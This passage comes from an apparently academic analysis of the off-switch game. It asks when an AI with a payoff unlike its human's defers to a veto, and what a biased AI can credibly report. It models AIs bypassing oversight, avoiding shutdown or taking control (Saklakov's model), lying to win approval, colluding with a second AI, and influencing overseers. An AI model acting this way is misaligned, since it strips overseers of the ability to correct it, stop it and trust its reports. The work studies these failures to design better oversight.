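At first, the human sees only the first digit of the version number, so she can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. The best plan is for the AI always to defer, and for her to allow the code on version 2.0 and veto it otherwise. The expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she can see the full number, the best plan is for the AI to run code A at once and defer only on code B, which she vetoes on version 1.0 and allows on the other two. The payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3, but the AI now bypasses her half the time. If it had continued to defer every time, the payoff would have risen only to 7/6 (own calculation).

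The extra digit lets the two players run the code in every case except the one where running it has a payoff of −5. Before, they couldn't do this because the human couldn't tell version 1.0 from version 1.1 when the AI asked about code B. Now that she can, the AI does best by asking only about code B. In other games, the plan that extra information makes possible requires the AI to defer more. Giving either player more information never lowers the payoff of the best plan, but it can make the AI defer more or less.

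If the AI can first tell the human everything it has seen, it has no reason to refuse to defer, since she can then make every decision herself. Limited communication may not help. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the AI one more possible message changes the best plan from always deferring to almost never deferring. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

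An AI may also fail to ask because it expects the human to approve the action anyway. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the operator can't see from the floor. Given the operator's values in this example, the grab is worth −840 if the bracket is bad and +430 if the shelf is sound. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a problem, so she values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would allow it. Asking her reduces the payoff by 100. Because the robot expects her to approve, it doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

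If the robot and the operator both understood that the robot asks only when something is wrong, the operator would stop the grab. Tong calculates that this understanding would raise their expected payoff by 96 compared with never asking, even though the robot is unsure whether she has these values. Since they have the same payoff, the harm comes from a failure to coordinate. The model's rules make the failure worse because the robot can only act or ask, while in the original off-switch game it could also switch itself off. Tong finds that over repeated rounds, the operator can come to treat a question as a warning.

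### When the AI doesn't value learning

The argument for deference resembles Good's theorem about free information, but Neth argues that a real AI might not meet the theorem's conditions. Designers might want an AI to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do, and such an AI can rationally refuse free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. An AI that uses ranges of probabilities because it lacks the evidence for precise ones can also rationally refuse free evidence. An AI might also doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly, since exact updating is too hard to compute in general and any physical system can malfunction.

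These objections have less force against the basic game than against Good's theorem. If Harriet's veto stops the booking automatically, Robbie doesn't have to update its beliefs or make a further choice. Since deferring to a rational Harriet is no worse at any value of U_H, even a very cautious Robbie has no reason to avoid it. Neth acknowledges that the objection depends on how the game works. Aversion to information becomes a problem when Robbie hears Harriet's answer and then decides for itself.

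An AI that does value learning may still not defer. In Neth's example of the confident Robbie, suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. If she says "no", there is still about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. She stands to gain far more than she could lose, so booking it is worth about 2.8 on average (own calculation), and Robbie would book whatever she said. Listening and then deciding is worth 40, the same as booking at once, while deferring is worth slightly less. Neth calls it "cold comfort" that such an AI would still have an incentive to listen.

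Robbie's reasoning is sound if its confidence is justified. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and if signals can mislead, designers have to worry about the AI's prior beliefs about those preferences instead. Neth also argues that rare failures matter, because a powerful AI could make a change that nobody can reverse. He sees a dilemma for anyone trying to prove that an AI will defer, since assumptions strong enough to support a proof may not hold for real systems, and weaker assumptions that cover more systems prove little. His examples show that the guarantee can fail but not how often it would, which depends on how confident the AI is, how reliable people are and how much is at stake.

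### What a refusal reveals about payoffs

An AI's refusal to defer does not by itself prove that its payoff differs from the human's. If Robbie books the hotel without asking Harriet, it might earn a commission, but it might also share her payoff and expect her to make a mistake, think a question would take too much of her time, or know something about the hotel that she doesn't. Wängberg and colleagues formalize this ambiguity for human error. In their model, a human who sometimes makes mistakes behaves just like one who sometimes wants the opposite.

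An investigator would have to rule out the other explanations before drawing that conclusion. Suppose Robbie is unsure whether Harriet would like the hotel and believes that she is reliable, that she knows everything it knows, and that asking her would not reduce the payoff. Suppose also that there is only one booking to make and Robbie has no other way to learn what she wants. An AI that maximizes Harriet's expected payoff would then defer. If Robbie still bypasses her, either its payoff differs from hers or it is failing to maximize the payoff they share.

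## When does an AI with different preferences still defer?

An AI that doesn't share the human's payoff still has good reason to leave its off switch alone if, on average, the actions the human would allow are good for the AI and the ones she would veto are bad for it.

To derive this, we give Robbie its own payoff and leave the rest of the basic game unchanged. The booking is now worth U_A to Robbie, and U_A may differ from U_H. Harriet still makes the same choices, because she already knows everything that matters to her decision and doesn't need to work out Robbie's motives.

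### The condition for deference

Robbie's payoffs are now as follows.

| Robbie's move | Harriet would allow the booking (U_H ≥ 0) | Harriet would veto it (U_H < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | U_A | U_A |
| Defer | U_A | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Bypassing and deferring differ only in the right-hand column. If Harriet would allow the booking anyway, Robbie gets U_A either way, so its choice depends on what the vetoed hotels are worth to it. Deferring is at least as good as bypassing exactly when

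E[U_A | U_H < 0] ≤ 0.

Call this the veto condition. Deferring and switching itself off differ only in the middle column, so deferring is at least as good as switching itself off exactly when

E[U_A | U_H ≥ 0] ≥ 0.

Call this the approval condition. Robbie's incentive to defer is the smaller of the two margins (own calculation):

Δ = min{E[−U_A | U_H < 0] · Pr(U_H < 0), E[U_A | U_H ≥ 0] · Pr(U_H ≥ 0)}.

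A common payoff always meets both conditions. If U_A equals U_H, the veto condition requires an average of negative numbers to be at most 0, and the approval condition requires an average of numbers that are all at least 0 to be at least 0. The formula then becomes the one in Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper. Many other payoffs also meet both conditions. Robbie would still defer if it cared a tenth as much as Harriet about every hotel, or if it liked and disliked the same hotels as Harriet, however differently it ranked them.

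Wängberg and colleagues also split the AI's payoff by whether the action is good or bad for the human, but their AI shares her payoff. The two conditions closely resemble one from information design, a field of economics that studies how an informed sender can influence someone else's choice. The sender recommends an action, and the receiver can ignore the recommendation. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains why a self-interested receiver follows a recommendation that meets the "obedience constraint". The recommended action must be worth at least as much to the receiver as any alternative, averaged over the situations in which the sender would recommend it. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) imposes the same constraint on every action the sender might recommend.

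In the hotel example, Harriet is the sender and can recommend "book" or "don't book". The veto condition and the approval condition are the obedience constraints for those recommendations. Robbie is therefore willing to defer exactly when it would follow Harriet's answer even if free to ignore it. When the veto condition fails, Robbie would still like to hear her answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth found that an AI that shares the human's payoff but might mishear her can also want to hear her answer without being willing to defer to it.

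*The Veto Variable* comes close to stating the veto condition for AI. It calculates the AI's expected loss from human oversight as the probability of an intervention times the loss the AI expects if one occurs. The result is negative, meaning a gain, if interventions tend to correct the AI's mistakes. In Russell's example, when Robbie shares Harriet's payoff, the probability of a veto is 0.4 and the expected loss if she vetoes is −20, so the expected loss from oversight is −8 (own calculation). Harriet's ability to veto is therefore worth 8 points to Robbie, which is its incentive to defer.

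### A fixed bias

Suppose Robbie cares about Harriet's payoff but also earns a commission worth b points on every booking. Then U_A = U_H + b. The hotels that Harriet would veto are worth −20 to her on average and b − 20 to Robbie, so the veto condition holds if b is at most 20. Deferring is worth 18 + 0.6b to Robbie, because he collects the commission only when she says yes. Bypassing her is worth 10 + b (own calculation).

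| Bias b | Deferring is worth, to Robbie | Bypassing is worth, to Robbie | What Robbie does | Harriet's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 10 | Defers | 18 |
| 10 | 24 | 20 | Defers | 18 |
| 20 | 30 | 30 | Either | 18 or 10 |
| 30 | 36 | 40 | Bypasses | 10 |

With a bias of 20, Robbie and Harriet disagree about every hotel worth between −20 and 0 to her. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) calls this kind of range a "disagreement interval", in a model of a principal who can delegate a yes-or-no decision to an agent with different preferences. Half of Harriet's vetoes fall within this interval and block bookings that Robbie wants. The other half block hotels worth less than −20 to her, which are bad for Robbie even with the commission. At b = 20, Robbie's losses from the first half exactly equal its gains from the second.

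As the bias b grows, Harriet's payoff stays at 18 until b reaches 20 and then falls to 10. At b = 21, Robbie gains only 0.4 points by bypassing her, while she loses 8. A growing bias would be hard to notice from results alone, since Harriet gets the same bookings from a Robbie with a bias of 19 as from one with no bias.

For any prior, an AI defers as long as its bias is no larger than the human's average loss from the actions she would veto. An AI can therefore be more biased and still defer when the actions are riskier, but the human also loses more if the bias exceeds the limit. If U_H is uniform from −60 to +40, the vetoed hotels are worth −30 on average, so Robbie defers up to b = 30. Above that, Harriet's expected payoff falls from 8 to −10, and she would be better off without an assistant. In Neth's example of a confident Robbie, with U_H between −10 and +90, the limit is only 5, but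 exceeding it lowers her payoff by half a point, from 40.5 to 40 (own calculation).

An AI with a fixed bias b bypasses the human only when her average loss from the actions she would have vetoed is less than b. Her expected loss from being bypassed is therefore less than b times the probability of a veto (own calculation). If the bias is small, the expected harm per action from bypassing her is also small, although it could add up over many actions.

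The probability of a veto affects how strong Robbie's incentive to defer is, but not theל bias at which it disappears. If Harriet vetoed only 1% of Robbie's proposals, and those were worth −20 to her on average, Robbie would still defer up to a bias of 20. But with a bias of 10, its incentive to defer would be 0.1 points instead of 4 (own calculation), so almost any inconvenience in asking her would outweigh it.

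A negative bias creates the opposite problem. If Robbie dislikes making bookings, the approval condition holds only when b is at least −30, because the hotels Harriet would allow are worth 30 to her on average. With a stronger aversion, Robbie would switch itself off, which is safe but leaves her with 0 instead of 18 (own calculation).

Harriet could keep a somewhat more biased Robbie willing to defer by promising to use her veto less. With a bias of 25, for example, Robbie would normally bypass her. If she vetoes only hotels worth less than −10 to her, those hotels are worth −25 to her on average and 0 to Robbie, so Robbie is willing to ask. Her expected payoff is then 17.5, compared with 10 if Robbie bypasses her (own calculation). But Robbie has to believe the promise. Once it has asked about a hotel worth −5 to her, Harriet would do better to break the promise and veto it, and if Robbie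 expects that, it won't ask. A rational human who can't commit in advance may therefore lose her veto altogether because she would use it too often.

### A loss from being switched off

So far, being switched off has been worth 0 to Robbie. Suppose it now costs Robbie c points, which Harriet doesn't share. Robbie then compares a vetoed booking with −c instead of 0, and the veto condition becomes

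E[U_A | U_H < 0] ≤ −c.

If Robbie also has a bias, the condition for deferring becomes b − 20 ≤ −c, or b + c ≤ 20. Deferring is worth 18 + 0.6b − 0.4c to Robbie and bypassing is worth 10 + b, so each point of b or c reduces the advantage of deferring by 0.4 (own calculation). An AI that agrees with the human about every hotel will still bypass her if being switched off lowers its payoff by more than 20. For an AI with a bias of 15, that threshold is 5.

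Shutdown can involve a loss without causing this problem, provided that both players bear it. If being off were worth −30 to Harriet as well as to Robbie, she would veto only hotels worth less than −30. Robbie would then have no reason to bypass her, because they would have a common payoff again (own calculation). The problem arises when the AI bears a loss that the human ignores. Compensating an AI for being shut down would reduce its loss (see the section on designs without a common payoff).

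An AI could have such a loss without any dislike of shutdown as such, if it expected to achieve more of its own goals by continuing to run. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a reward r at every step for as long as it runs. At each step humans shut it down with probability p. The AI can instead take control permanently by paying a one-off cost C. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much it values later rewards. Remaining under human control is worth

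r / (1 − γ(1 − p)),

and taking control at once is worth

γr / (1 − γ) − C.

With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, remaining under control is worth about 50 steps' reward, and taking control is worth 99 steps' reward minus C, the reward lost in taking control. The AI therefore takes control unless C exceeds about 49 steps' reward (own calculation).

By the same arithmetic, a small continuing reward could outweigh Robbie's reason to defer. Suppose Robbie gets no commission but receives a small reward each day for its other work, with the same discount factor of 0.99 per day. All its future rewards are then worth 99 times one day's reward. Just over 0.2 points a day would make c larger than 20 (own calculation), and Robbie would bypass Harriet on a booking that might be worth anywhere from −40 to +60.

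However, Saklakov's model leaves out the main reason for deferring, which is that a shutdown can save the AI from a bad action. In the model, the probability of shutdown is the same whether or not the AI is about to do something harmful. The model also assumes that an attempt to take control always succeeds. It shows how strong the motive to avoid shutdown could be in an AI that sees no benefit in human judgment, but we can learn little from it about an AI that does.

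### When the veto tells the AI nothing it cares about

Now suppose that Robbie cares only about its commission, so every booking is worth a fixed positive amount v to it, whatever the hotel is worth to Harriet. Bypassing her yields v, and deferring yields v times the probability that she approves. In Russell's example that probability is 0.6, so with a commission of 10, deferring is worth 6 and bypassing her is worth 10 (own calculation).

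Those two figures are the same as when Robbie shared Harriet's payoff but she decided by tossing a weighted coin. Here Harriet is informed and rational, but her reasons are unrelated to what Robbie values, so her decision is no more useful to Robbie than a coin toss.

Making Robbie less sure of Harriet's preferences wouldn't make Robbie defer. It would change only Robbie's estimate of how likely she is to refuse, and any chance of refusal is a reason to bypass her.

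Robbie strictly gains by asking Harriet only if her answer gives it new information about U_A. Making Robbie unsure of its own payoff isn't enough. If U_A is uncertain but unrelated to U_H, the hotels she vetoes are worth as much to Robbie on average as the others, so it prefers to bypass her if that average is above 0 and to switch itself off if it is below. If Robbie knows exactly what a booking is worth to it, it will book if U_A is positive and do nothing if U_A is negative. It then never strictly gains by asking, even if its payoff usually resembles hers (own calculation).

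People may also have useful information about the AI's mistakes, not just about human values. *The Veto Variable* notes that an AI that is certain of its objective could still welcome oversight if it expected people to catch mistakes in how it carried the objective out. A Robbie that cared only about commissions could want Harriet to check its bookings if it sometimes lost money by entering the wrong dates. This gives a selfish AI a reason to defer, but the reason weakens as the AI makes fewer mistakes or comes to believe that it does.

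If Robbie's payoff is the opposite of Harriet's, as in the zero-sum game described earlier, both conditions fail, and deferring is never better than the best alternative. With Russell's numbers, Robbie switches itself off. If U_H instead runs from −60 to +40, bypassing Harriet is worth +10 to Robbie and deferring is worth −8, so Robbie books the hotel and leaves her with an expected −10 (own calculation). An opposed AI with only one available action is therefore dangerous only when that action is bad for the human on average.

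### How much correlation is enough?

Most payoffs an AI might have would lie between a shared payoff and an unrelated one. A standard way to model such cases is to treat U_H and U_A as jointly normal with correlation ρ. A correlation of 1 means that the two values rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Suppose each value has an average m standard deviations above 0, so an AI with a high m is confident that the action is good for both players. What correlation does it take for such an AI to defer?

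For jointly normal values, the AI's expected payoff given the human's is a straight line:

E[U_A | U_H] = μ_A + ρσ_A · (U_H − μ_H)/σ_H,

where μ_A and μ_H are the two averages and σ_A and σ_H the two standard deviations. If U_H is one standard deviation below its average, the AI should expect U_A to be ρ standard deviations below its own.

The next step is to find how far below average U_H is when the human vetoes the action. The normal distribution's conditional mean gives φ(m)/(1 − Φ(m)) standard deviations, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at m and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of m. Multiplying by ρ gives the number of standard deviations by which a veto lowers the AI's estimate of U_A. The estimate starts m standard deviations above 0, and the veto condition requires the veto to bring it down to 0 or below. So the AI defers when

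ρ ≥ m · (1 − Φ(m)) / φ(m).

The approval condition holds automatically when neither m nor ρ is negative. The table gives the resulting thresholds (own calculation).

| Average of each value, in standard deviations above 0 (m) | Probability of a veto | Average distance of a vetoed U_H below its mean, in standard deviations | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.14 | 0.44 |
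| 1 | 16% | 1.53 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.37 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 3.28 | 0.91 |

An AI with no idea whether the action is good or bad will defer if its values have any positive correlation with the human's. An AI that is confident the action is good for it needs a much stronger correlation, because a veto has to reverse that expectation. At m = 2, a veto implies that U_H is on average 2.37 standard deviations below what the AI expected. The AI will accept the veto only if its own expected payoff falls by at least 84% of that amount.

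If m is negative, so that the action looks bad for both players, the AI needs the same correlation to defer as it does when m is positive and of the same size. The approval condition is then the hard one to meet, because Harriet's approval has to be enough to make the AI act when it would otherwise switch itself off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves a similar symmetry for an AI that shares the human's payoff.

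Agrawal and colleagues also show that when the AI and a noisily rational human share a payoff, the AI defers exactly when |μ| is at most σ²/(2β), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its belief about that payoff and β again measures the human's unreliability. If the beliefs in the two hotel examples are replaced by bell curves with the same means and standard deviations, Russell's AI defers to a human with β up to about 42 if they share a payoff, or to a rational human whose payoff has a correlation of at least 0.34 with its own. For Neth's more confident AI, β can be no higher than about 10, or the correlation no lower than 0.75 (own calculation). The more confident AI therefore defers only if the human is more reliable or her payoff is more strongly correlated with its own.

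These thresholds assume that the action looks equally promising to both players, relative to the spread of each one's values. If it looks better to the AI, the required correlation rises in proportion. When the human's average is 1 standard deviation above 0 and the AI's is more than about 1.53 standard deviations above 0, even a perfect correlation isn't enough (own calculation). This is again the effect of bias, because correlation only measures whether two values move together. Two players can rank hotels identically and still disagree about which are worth booking.

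### Agreement matters most on the actions the human would veto

Outside the bell-curve case, a correlation can mislead, because it reflects agreement about all the hotels, while the choice between deferring and bypassing depends only on the ones Harriet would veto.

A Robbie could value every bad hotel as Harriet does but rank the good ones in reverse. A good hotel worth U_H to her would be worth 60 − U_H to Robbie, so her favourite would be worth almost nothing to it. Across all hotels, the correlation between their values is only 0.57. This Robbie's incentive to defer is still 8 points, the same as if it shared her payoff, because the hotels she vetoes are still worth −20 to it on average and the ones she allows are still worth 30.

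Now imagine a Robbie that agrees with Harriet exactly about every good hotel but values every bad one at +5. The correlation is much higher, at 0.92, but this Robbie books without asking her, because booking is worth 20 to it and deferring is worth 18. Harriet's expected payoff falls from 18 to 10 as a result (own calculation).

A developer who tested an AI mainly on requests that people approve could find near-perfect agreement even if the AI would bypass those people when they refused. Tests on actions that people would refuse are more informative, but these cases are harder to collect because well-run systems rarely propose such actions. The AI doesn't need to agree with every refusal to defer, because the veto condition concerns an average. It can regret a few vetoes as long as the others prevent outcomes that are bad enough for it.

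The same reasoning applies to an AI that is entirely benevolent. *The Veto Variable* points out that the people who hold the off switch, such as operators, laboratories and regulators, are only a small part of the population whose welfare an AI might serve. They also respond to liability, competition and political pressure, which may have little to do with that welfare. An AI could therefore care about everyone and still have a different payoff from its overseers. The paper argues that an AI could make a veto less likely without disabling anything, by influencing the overseers or making itself indispensable. It also argues that a goal of promoting human welfare doesn't rule this out unless that welfare includes people's control over the AI.

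Whether such an AI defers depends on the kind of mistakes its overseer makes. A benevolent AI can defer to a very strict overseer, provided that the overseer still stops the worst actions. Suppose Robbie shares Harriet's payoff, but her employer's travel office holds the switch. If the office is overcautious and vetoes every hotel worth less than t to Harriet, the vetoed hotels are worth (t − 40)/2 to her on average. Robbie defers as long as this average is not positive, so t can be as high as 40, at which point the office vetoes 80% of Robbie's proposals. But if the office chose hotels on grounds unrelated to Harriet's interests, such as a contract with a particular chain, the vetoed hotels would be worth +10 to her on average, and Robbie would bypass the office however rarely it used its veto (own calculation).

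### From one action to many

An AI that defers on one kind of action may bypass the human on another. Suppose Robbie has a bias of 5 on everything it buys for Harriet. It will ask about the hotel, because there it asks whenever its bias is below 20. But if it is choosing a breakfast worth between −4 and +6 to her, the options she would veto are worth −2 to her on average. Robbie's bias outweighs that, so it will order without asking, and Harriet's expected payoff from the breakfast falls from 1.8 to 1. If the bias were proportional to the stakes, as a percentage commission might be, it would be 0.5 on the breakfast and Robbie would ask about both (own calculation).

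Only an AI with no fixed bias would defer on every possible action, because even with a small bias, some action has low enough stakes for the AI to bypass the human or switch itself off. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, reach a similar conclusion about the opposite decision, whether a human should delegate to an AI. They note that people often delegate to others with different interests, such as a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay, because the adviser's knowledge outweighs the conflict. In their model, the human is unsure of both the AI's beliefs and its values.

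Herrmann and colleagues prove that the human should be willing to delegate every decision only if the AI shares every preference between acts that she would have after learning its beliefs and values. For a limited set of decisions, much less agreement can be enough. In their example, someone will face a single bet on rain and can leave it to a forecaster who always says 40% or 60%. She knows that the forecaster is underconfident, since it always rains after a forecast of 60% and never after one of 40%. She should let the forecaster decide whatever the odds turn out to be, even though at some odds the forecaster will turn down a bet that she would have accepted after hearing the forecast.

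Applied to an AI's decision to defer, their result suggests that near-perfect agreement is necessary only if people want deference on every action an AI could take. A developer who can restrict an AI to a known set of actions can accept more disagreement, but must check the veto condition for that set. The developer would have to repeat the check whenever the AI gained new abilities, since a bias too small to matter for the old actions could matter for the new ones.

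## What can the human learn from an AI that wants something else?

In the previous section, Harriet knew everything that mattered to her decision. Often, though, the AI knows something the human needs to know, such as whether a piece of code will crash her computer. She can try to learn it from what the AI tells her, or from its decision to ask her. How much she learns depends on what the AI wants her to do.

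### Why the best plan may not hold

Researchers who assume a common payoff can look for the optimal policy pair and suppose that a well-designed AI will follow its half. When the payoffs differ, they can no longer suppose this. For example, with a commission of 30 on each booking, Robbie bypasses Harriet even though deferring would raise their combined payoff from 50 to 54 (own calculation).

The analysis therefore has to find an equilibrium instead. If one player has private information, an equilibrium also includes what the other player concludes from each move, and those conclusions must be consistent with how the first player behaves.

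In the File Deletion Game of Garber and colleagues, running legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while running modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. Under the best shared plan, which has an average payoff of 7/4, the AI runs legacy code without asking. It asks about modern code, which the human allows only on version 2.0.

Now suppose the AI gets b extra points whenever the code runs, perhaps because its developers rewarded it for finishing tasks. When it sees modern code, it expects 0.5 × (5 + b) points from waiting and 0.5 × (5 + b) + 0.5 × (−5 + b) = b points from running the code at once. It therefore waits if b is at most 5, which is the veto condition from the previous section applied to modern code. In that case, the human gets 7/4, the same as if the AI shared her payoff. If b is above 5, the AI runs everything without asking, and her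 payoff falls to 1/2, the average of the four cases. At b = 5.1, the AI gains only 0.05 points by bypassing her on modern code (own calculation).

When b is at most 1, there is a second equilibrium, in which the AI asks only about legacy code and runs modern code at once. A human who knows this allows the code on version 1.0 and vetoes it on version 2.0, and she gets 3/4. Both players would be one point better off in the first equilibrium, but neither can get them there by changing only its own plan (own calculation). The AI's question means "this code is modern" in the first equilibrium and "this code is legacy" in the second. If the human misreads it, she allows the code in exactly the cases where she should veto it.

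### What a biased adviser can say

The obvious remedy is for the AI to tell the human what it has seen. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly change either player's payoff, bind nobody and can't be checked. When the players share a payoff, the human can believe what the AI tells her. When their payoffs differ, she has to consider what the AI would have said if the facts had been different.

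Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, gave the standard analysis of a game in which an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. In their model, the sender divides the possibilities into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth, so it never reveals exactly what it knows. Under some further assumptions, the receiver expects to do better as the two players' preferences become more alike, if they coordinate on the most informative equilibrium. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found incorrect statements in the proof that these equilibria exist and supplied a corrected proof, so the theorem still holds.

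Suppose Robbie has researched a city's hotels and knows the right amount for Harriet to spend on a room, which is equally likely to be anything from $100 to $200. Harriet chooses how much to spend, and her loss is the square of the gap between her choice and the right amount, so being off by $20 is four times as bad as being off by $10. Robbie wants her to spend $10 more than the right amount.

If Harriet believed Robbie's figures, it would add $10 to each of them. If she subtracted $10 to correct for this, it would add $20. This means no exact figure from Robbie is credible, though a vaguer message can be. Robbie could say only whether the right amount is below or above $130, and Harriet would then spend $115 or $165, the middle of the range she has been told. If the right amount is exactly $130, Robbie would like her to spend $140, which is $25 from either choice, so it has no preference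 between the two messages. Below $130 it prefers the lower message and above $130 the higher one, so it has no reason to lie (own calculation).

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, derives the general rule for this case. Put the right amount on a scale from 0 to 1 and express the bias b on the same scale, so that $10 becomes 0.1. Write θₙ for the boundaries between intervals. At each boundary, the sender must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, which requires

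θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one before by 4b. Robbie wants Harriet to spend more, so its low reports can be fairly precise, but its high ones have to be vague. With two intervals, the boundary lies at 1/2 − 2b. Once b reaches 1/4, the boundary is at 0, the lower interval disappears, and Robbie can no longer tell Harriet anything about the price. N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, so a third message requires a bias below 1/12 and a fourth a bias below 1/24 (own calculation). In dollars, Robbie can send three messages with a bias of $5, two with a bias of $10, and none that would inform Harriet with a bias of $25.

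At every bias, even zero, there is what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver learns nothing. If Harriet ignores what Robbie tells her, Robbie loses nothing by sending messages that carry no information, and if its messages carry no information, she is right to ignore them. A small bias therefore makes informative talk possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### When honest reports survive a large bias

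The limit of 1/4 applies when the possibilities form a continuous range, so the sender can always exaggerate a little. Wolitzky points out that with only a few separate possibilities, a sender with a small enough bias may tell the whole truth, because it can't shade its report "just a bit".

The File Deletion Game has only two kinds of code. Suppose the developers make the switch impossible to bypass. The AI must then always leave the decision to the human, but it can first tell her which kind of code it has. If it sends no message, she gets 1 on average. If it reports its code honestly, she runs the code only when it suits her version, and her average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

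Honest reporting is an equilibrium here at any bias. If the AI says "legacy", the human runs the code only on version 1.0, and if it says "modern", only on version 2.0. Each version is equally likely, so the code has a 50% chance of running either way. Lying therefore can't increase the AI's chance of receiving b, and it makes any code that does run go to the wrong version, which the AI dislikes too (own calculation).

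This fails if one version is more common. Suppose the human has version 1.0 with probability 3/4. Calling modern code "legacy" then raises the chance that the code will run from 1/4 to 3/4, which adds b/2 to the AI's expected bonus. It also turns an expected gain of 5/4 from the code into an expected loss of 15/4, a difference of 5. The AI therefore tells the truth only if b is at most 10. Above that, the AI says "legacy" whatever the code is, so the human learns nothing and her payoff falls from 1.75 to 0.5 (own calculation).

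The human's private information also helps keep the AI honest. If the versions are again equally likely but the AI can read the version number before it reports, an AI with a bias above 5 will call the code "legacy" on version 1.0 and "modern" on version 2.0, whatever the code is. The human can no longer rely on its reports, and she gets 1 instead of 2 (own calculation). Similarly, an assistant with wide access to its user's files can work out which lie will get its proposal approved.

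Honest messages help less if the AI can bypass the switch. The table gives the human's payoff in her best equilibrium, with equally likely versions that only she can see (own calculation).

| The AI's bias b | It can bypass her and can't send messages | It can bypass her and can send messages | It can't bypass her and can send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 7/4 | 2 | 2 |
| Above 1, up to 5 | 7/4 | 7/4 | 2 |
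| Above 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

With a bias between 1 and 5, the AI could report legacy code honestly but prefers to run it. Above 5, it also runs modern code without asking. Communication then doesn't help the human, because the AI doesn't wait for her answer. Securing the switch is worth up to 1.5 points to her in this example, mostly because it gives the AI a reason to share information with her.

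### Advice from an AI that always wants a yes

In the extreme case, Robbie cares only about its commission. If saying "you'll like this hotel" gets a booking, Robbie will say it about every hotel, so the human learns nothing from it. Wolitzky notes that a sender who always wants the same one of two actions can't say anything informative.

An AI that wants something else may still be able to tell the human which of two options, such as two hotels, is better. Wolitzky gives an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and the buyer will buy at most one. The seller knows what each good is worth to the buyer, and only the buyer knows the value of buying nothing. Each of these three values is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good it sells, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. The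 better good is worth 2/3 on average, so telling the buyer which one it is raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains as well.

If two hotels pay the same commission, a Robbie that wants commissions can therefore credibly tell Harriet which one she would prefer, but not whether she should travel at all. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because the seller's reports might instead reflect any slight private preference it had between the goods.

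Harriet could also ask a second AI. Wolitzky describes a simple case in which competition makes senders fully honest because the receiver punishes any disagreement with an action that both senders dislike. In the File Deletion Game where version 1.0 has probability 3/4, suppose two AIs see the same code and the human promises to veto it if their reports differ. An AI that lies alone gets 0, so honesty is an equilibrium at any bias. But when b exceeds 10 and the code is modern, the AIs do better if they both call it "legacy" and the human believes them (own calculation). Two copies of the same model might easily coordinate on this, so a second opinion is much less useful if it comes from an AI with the same bias.

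### Handing over the decision

When talk conveys so little, Harriet might do better to let Robbie decide. Economists call this delegation, and Bengt Holmström's 1980 discussion paper *On the Theory of Delegation* is an early treatment. A receiver of cheap talk does whatever seems best to her after hearing the message, but under delegation she gives up that freedom in advance. Wolitzky explains that this commitment makes more outcomes possible.

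In the room-price example, a Robbie with a free hand spends b more than the right amount, so Harriet's loss is b². If she listens to its advice and decides for herself, her expected loss in the best equilibrium with N messages is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

With two or more messages, this is always larger than b². She can also give Robbie a spending limit, and the best one is the top of the range minus the bias, or $190 when the bias is $10. The table gives her average squared loss in each case (own calculation).

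| Robbie's bias | Harriet takes its advice | Robbie decides freely | Robbie decides up to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 159 | 25 | 23 |
| $10 | 308 | 100 | 87 |
| $25 | 833 | 625 | 417 |
| $40 | 833 | 1,600 | 747 |

If Harriet spent $150 without listening to anyone, her loss would be 833. Letting Robbie decide without limits is better than that as long as its bias is below about $29, so at some levels of bias its advice is worthless but it would still make a better decision than she would. With the right limit, delegation helps at any bias below $50 (own calculation).

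Dessein (2002) reaches the same conclusion more generally in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*. A principal should delegate to a better-informed agent rather than ask for its advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. The agent's bias makes every decision a little worse for her, but losing information in communication can do more harm.

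Delegation works only if Harriet doesn't take the decision back. If Robbie has a bias of $10 and chooses $160, she can work out that the right amount is $150. If she then corrects the choice, Robbie will learn to ask for more, and they will be back to cheap talk. Dessein also finds that a principal who delegates but keeps a veto typically does worse than one who gives up the veto, unless the conflict is extreme. This could happen because an agent who fears a veto tailors its proposals to get them accepted, so they reveal less of what it knows.

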